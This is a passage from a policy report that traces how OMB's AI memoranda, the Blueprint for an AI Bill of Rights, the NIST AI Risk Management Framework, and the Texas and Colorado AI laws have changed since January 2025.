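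Friedler and Selbst are less certain about the discrimination protections. The new memorandum is about a third shorter, so OMB may have cut some passages just because they were repetitive. But the words "equity" and "bias" are gone, and agencies that once had to mitigate harmful bias whether or not it was illegal now have to make "appropriate mitigations". Friedler and Selbst conclude that OMB probably meant to weaken the protections.

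Friedler and Selbst add that the administration takes a narrow view of what is illegal. In a separate 2025 order, President Trump rejected disparate impact, the legal theory that a practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal effects, even without intent. They argue that he misstated current law, and that this theory matters more for algorithms than theories based on intentional discrimination. The vendor of the fraud tool, for example, may never have intended to treat the groups differently.

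Friedler co-wrote the Blueprint and contributed to the 2024 memorandum, so she has an interest in showing that this work lasted. Others have reached similar conclusions about its structure. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) judged that OMB's new memoranda on AI use and procurement "largely reaffirm the same strategy", but did not mention the loss of notice and opt-out. It also described public disclosure of waivers as new, although OMB had already required it in 2024. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) found similar elements in both versions but called the new model "more flexible" and "agency-driven".

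IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use procurement standards* includes the view that agencies will find a single category easier to apply. In it, Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology saw a "clear tension" between the memoranda's goals and the administration's reported uses of AI. He cited reports that the Department of Government Efficiency had used AI to help decide whether federal employees should keep their jobs.

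### What agencies reported

Under both memoranda, the agencies largely assessed themselves, and the results were uneven from the start. For 2024, the Department of Veterans Affairs reported 145 rights- or safety-impacting uses and had extensions for almost all of them. Friedler and Selbst describe its completed evaluations as thoughtful. The Justice Department reported 140 such uses and took no extensions. It listed the key risks as "None" for every deployed use it had to assess, including a gunshot detection system with well-known accuracy problems.

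When the new deadline arrived in April 2026, reporters contacted 28 agencies for FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. Veterans Affairs had completed the compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses and retired four others or moved them back to an earlier stage. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that the independent review was incomplete. The State Department's inventory had no information about appeals for either of its two remaining high-impact uses.

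The departments of Commerce, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security, Justice and Transportation neither answered FedScoop nor posted updated inventories. Homeland Security's high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that agents use to identify people from photographs. Without public updates, outsiders could not check whether these departments had followed the required practices.

Formal waivers were rare. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) required agencies to provide information about any they had granted, but most inventories did not mention any. The Energy Department waived independent review for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, even though it did not classify the tool as high-impact.

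Some agencies reclassified their systems instead. The Energy Department removed two Microsoft Copilot products from the high-impact category, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These decisions may have been correct, since an office assistant is not necessarily a principal basis for decisions about anyone. But a reclassified system is exempt from all the minimum practices, not only those a waiver would name.

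The same question arose over federal hiring in August 2026. OMB presumes that AI used for pre-employment screening is high-impact if it is a principal basis for a decision. According to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI that helps evaluate applicants is probably not high-impact. Whether that is right depends on how heavily hiring officials rely on the AI's output.

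Staff shortages may limit an agency's compliance even when it accepts that the rules apply. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that assessment from an IT official at the Agriculture Department. OMB still requires human oversight of high-impact AI but lets each agency decide how much is suitable.

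## What has become of each document since January 2025

### The Blueprint under a new president

Executive Order 14110, in which President Biden told OMB to draw on both documents, lasted less than 15 months. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, as one of many revocations listed in the White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025). In March he reported the revocation to Congress in a document published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 119-28* (2025).

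Nobody appears to have formally withdrawn the Blueprint. Trump's list of rescissions contained only executive orders and presidential memoranda, and the Blueprint was neither. Three days later he told officials to review what agencies had done under Executive Order 14110, but OSTP had published the Blueprint a year before that order. Withdrawing the Blueprint would have had little legal effect, since it was never binding.

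The White House removed the Blueprint from its website. The most direct report is an advocacy page posted the next day, *On day one, Trump rescinds Biden executive order on AI*, which says the removal was immediate. Two trade publications support it. Capacity's *Trump revokes Biden AI rules in favour of 'free speech' development* reported that the link to Biden's AI order led to an error message. In April, OrangeSlices' *Resource* linked to a set of Biden-era AI documents, including the Blueprint, because "many of these have been removed".

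New presidents routinely remake the White House website, according to NBC News' *Government webpages vanish under Trump, from DEI to reproductive rights*, so the removal was not necessarily a judgment on the Blueprint. The National Archives still hosts the document on its preserved copy of the Biden White House site, and some of its provisions survive in OMB's 2025 memorandum.

### What states took from the Blueprint

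According to the same advocacy page, the Blueprint has had "a profound influence" on state and local law. The clearest evidence is two state measures from 2023, neither of which gave people rights they could enforce against companies. California's legislature passed a nonbinding resolution, Senate Concurrent Resolution 17, that endorsed the Blueprint's principles by name. Connecticut passed a law that required a working group to assess the Blueprint and advise on a state AI bill of rights based on it.

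A New York bill from the same period, the "New York artificial intelligence bill of rights", would have put into law a list of rights that closely follows the Blueprint's, from safe and effective systems to the option of dealing with a human. The legislature did not pass it that session. Other bills share little with the Blueprint beyond the name. The "Artificial Intelligence Bill of Rights" that Florida senators considered for 2026 was mainly about companion chatbots, children's accounts and the use of people's likenesses.

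Colorado has enacted several of the same protections without citing the Blueprint. Its *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies from January 1, 2027 to automated tools that materially influence decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. Companies must tell people that they use such a tool, but a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the company has 30 days to explain in plain language what it decided and what part the tool played.

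That person can then ask to correct inaccurate personal data and to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must have the authority to overturn the decision and consider the available primary evidence, and may not default to the tool's output. OSTP's principle on human alternatives was less specific about what a reviewer should do. But the Colorado law doesn't require companies to test tools for disparities before using them, limit the data they collect, or let people opt out in advance.

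The resemblance does not prove that Colorado copied the Blueprint, since older federal laws already required lenders to explain credit denials. Colorado lets lenders use the notices they send under those laws to meet the new requirements if the notices contain enough information. The law also excludes activities related to fraud prevention technology. If a company in Colorado ran a tool like the benefits agency's, applicants whose payments the tool delayed would probably have none of these new rights.

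### The order to revise the AI RMF

In its AI Action Plan of July 23, 2025, the White House told NIST to change the AI RMF's text rather than drop the document, because Congress requires NIST to maintain a framework. NIST summarizes its task as removing references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (Ghavi and Katsuki, 2025) describes the plan's strategic focus as a competitive edge over China.

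Version 1.0 has less on these subjects than the instruction suggests. The table below covers the executive summary, the Core and the main related passages elsewhere.

| Subject | Direct references | Related passages |
|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | None in the executive summary or the Core | None in the executive summary or the Core |
| DEI | Govern 3, on workforce diversity, equity, inclusion and accessibility | Govern 3.1, on diverse teams; Map 1.2, on demographic diversity; equity in the description of fairness; "inequitable" outcomes and "inclusive" growth in the executive summary |
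| Climate change | None in the executive summary or the Core | Measure 2.12, on environmental impact and sustainability; Map 1.1, on effects on the planet; the environment and sustainability in the executive summary |

NIST could therefore comply by rewriting only Govern 3 and a few phrases. A broader revision might delete Measure 2.12, the only subcategory devoted to environmental impact. Organizations following the framework would then have no prompt to assess the energy their models use. NIST could hardly remove fairness altogether, because the 2020 act requires it to define the term. Measure 2.11, on fairness and bias, does not mention DEI, so the benefits agency would probably still find advice to test its fraud tool for bias.

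In July 2024, NIST published a companion document, the Generative AI Profile, to adapt the framework to systems that produce text, images and other content. The profile does cover misinformation, treating false or misleading content as one of the risks of these systems, but the Action Plan's instruction mentions only the framework.

The administration's reasons are mostly about government policy in general. In the order that revoked Biden's, Trump wrote that DEI had replaced merit and equality with a "divisive and dangerous preferential hierarchy", and he blamed "climate extremism" for inflation and burdensome regulation. The Action Plan places NIST's task in a section on protecting free speech and American values. The free speech argument has little to do with version 1.0, which contains almost nothing about misinformation to remove and gives no instructions about what to publish. Supporters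 have a stronger case on Govern 3, which prioritizes workforce diversity, because that is a personnel policy and people who want safe AI can disagree about it.

Critics objected to the administration's direction before the Action Plan came out. In February, Roll Call's *Trump reboots AI policy* (2025) reported that Trump was scrapping protections against biased algorithms and that some people feared AI would spread unchecked. That concern applies more directly to the revoked executive order than to a few phrases in a voluntary framework. But NIST had a practical reason to recommend diverse teams, since people with different backgrounds are more likely to question assumptions and notice problems. If NIST deletes the recommendation, organizations can still keep such teams, but the framework would no longer include that reason for having them.

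### Where the revision stands

NIST has not finished revising the framework. Its *AI Risk Management Framework* page still described version 1.0 as under revision in June 2026, and its resource site had a similar notice in August. NIST had not released a public draft by early December. Deleting the references would not take 16 months, so NIST may be making wider changes, but it hasn't described any.

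NIST has published other work in response to the Action Plan. Its *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop where more than 400 people discussed how to handle attacks on AI systems and harm from their misuse or malfunction.

NIST is also extending the framework while revising it. On April 7, 2026, it released a concept note for a profile on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure. The profile will point operators to specific risk management practices to consider when they use AI. A power company, for example, could then start from practices selected for its sector instead of choosing among all 72 subcategories. The profile is at an early stage, so operators still have to work from the general framework.

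In the meantime, people continue to use version 1.0. In *NIST AI RMF 1.0*, Saxton (2026) matched all 72 of the framework's subcategories to his own set of controls for companies adopting AI. He judged in November that his controls met 47 directly and 25 in part.

The revised framework may also have a new name. On September 29, 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", or SI. Dickey's *AI by any other name* reports that the order leaves existing legal definitions unchanged for now. By the next day, NIST had retitled its general AI page *Super intelligence*, but the page's menu still listed the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name. In November, NIST (2026) released a draft report on attacks against machine learning that refers to "SI systems" throughout.

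### How Texas gives NIST's guidance legal effect

Texas has attached legal consequences to a voluntary framework. The Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a chapter of the state's business code, took effect on January 1, 2026. It bans several uses of AI, including developing or deploying a system with the intent to discriminate unlawfully or to encourage suicide, violence or crime. The bill that created the chapter, *H.B. No. 149*, covers anyone who does business in Texas or makes a product or service that Texans use. The legislature had no regular session in 2026 in which to amend it.

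The state attorney general enforces the chapter and must give a company 60 days to fix a violation before suing. After that, the penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for each violation the company could have fixed and $80,000 to $200,000 for each one it could not. A continuing violation costs $2,000 to $40,000 a day.

A company is not liable if it discovers its own violation in one of several ways. Testing and feedback from other people count whether or not the company follows a framework. An internal review counts only if the company substantially complies with the latest version of NIST's Generative AI Profile or another recognized framework for managing AI risk. The AI RMF would almost certainly qualify as one. Jackson Walker's *Texas 89th Legislature* summarizes this as a defense for any company that complies with the profile, but the statute also requires the company to have discovered the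 violation.

The defense matters less than it appears to because the chapter bans only intentional discrimination. Suppose a landlord's screening tool rejects twice as many applicants from one racial group, although nobody meant it to. Texas does not treat disparate impact alone as proof of intent, so the landlord may not need a defense under the chapter. The defense would be more useful if an internal review found that an employee had deliberately set up the tool to reject that group.

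Because the statute refers to the latest version of the profile, NIST can change what Texas companies must do to qualify without a vote in Texas. If NIST published the next version under a "super intelligence" title, lawyers might dispute whether it was still the document the statute names. The provision for other recognized frameworks would probably settle the dispute in companies' favor.

### Colorado's reversal

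Colorado had planned to give the AI RMF a larger role. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024) required companies using high-risk AI to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. It also required most of them to run a risk management program that was reasonable in light of the latest AI RMF or a similar standard.

Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) describes a program consistent with the framework as a way for companies to demonstrate reasonable care. To earn a legal presumption of reasonable care under the repealed act, a company also had to meet its other duties in the same section, such as annual impact assessments and notices to consumers. A company that found and cured a violation had a separate defense if it otherwise complied with both the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001, an international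 standard for managing AI, or with another suitable framework.

Colorado's AI Act never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it, and the US Justice Department joined the suit, according to ComplianceHub's *Colorado SB189 Passed AI Act Repealed*. Scace (2026) reports in *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* that a federal court temporarily blocked enforcement on April 27, 2026. Governor Jared Polis signed the act's replacement 17 days later.

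| Provision | 2024 act | 2026 act |
|---|---|---|
| Duty of care against algorithmic discrimination | Yes | No |
| Risk management program | Yes, with the AI RMF as one benchmark | No |
| Impact assessment | Yes, at least annually | No |
| Notice that the company uses the system | Yes | Yes |
| Explanation of an adverse decision | Yes | Yes, within 30 days |
| Correction of personal data | Yes | Yes |
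| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Defense linked to the AI RMF | Yes, after curing the violation | No |

Colorado thus dropped the duties closest to NIST's process and kept several that resemble the Blueprint's, though it also dropped the specific duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. Companies can still be liable under the state's older discrimination laws, and complying with the new act is not a defense.

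### Federal pressure on state laws

Federal officials have tried to limit state regulation of AI but have not yet displaced it. When the governor of Texas signed HB 149, the state's AI bill, in 2025, Congress was considering a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. In his signing message, the Office of the Texas Governor's *Texas HB 149 Responsible Artificial Intelligence Act*, he gave state agencies instructions in case the ban passed. The US Senate removed the ban from the budget bill that July.

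Trump then issued an executive order against state AI laws in December 2025. A Justice Department task force on AI litigation and a White House proposal to Congress added to the pressure. GLACIS (2026), a compliance vendor, pointed out in June that only Congress or a court could override state law and that neither had done so. It described Colorado's change as a state decision, not a federal one. That is formally correct, but Ropes & Gray's *Colorado Scales Back AI Law with Targeted Implications for Health Care* (2026) attributes the new law partly to federal scrutiny, and the court order had already stopped the old law. xAI's lawsuit could delay the replacement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

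### What a company gains by following the AI RMF

Under Texas law, a company that follows the AI RMF gets the narrow defense for violations it finds through internal review. If the attorney general investigates a complaint, he can ask for a system's purpose, training data, performance measures and known limitations, and how the company monitors it after deployment. A company that has carried out the Map and Measure functions should have most of this information on file.

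The framework will provide no special defense under Colorado's new act, but some of its practices will help companies comply. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* suggests that companies consider keeping an inventory of their AI tools so they can give the required notices. The AI RMF recommends an inventory in Govern 1.6. Colorado divides fault for unlawful discrimination between the developer of a tool and the company using it. Test results and records of known limitations could help show which of them was responsible. They could also count against a company that had knowingly accepted a disparity.
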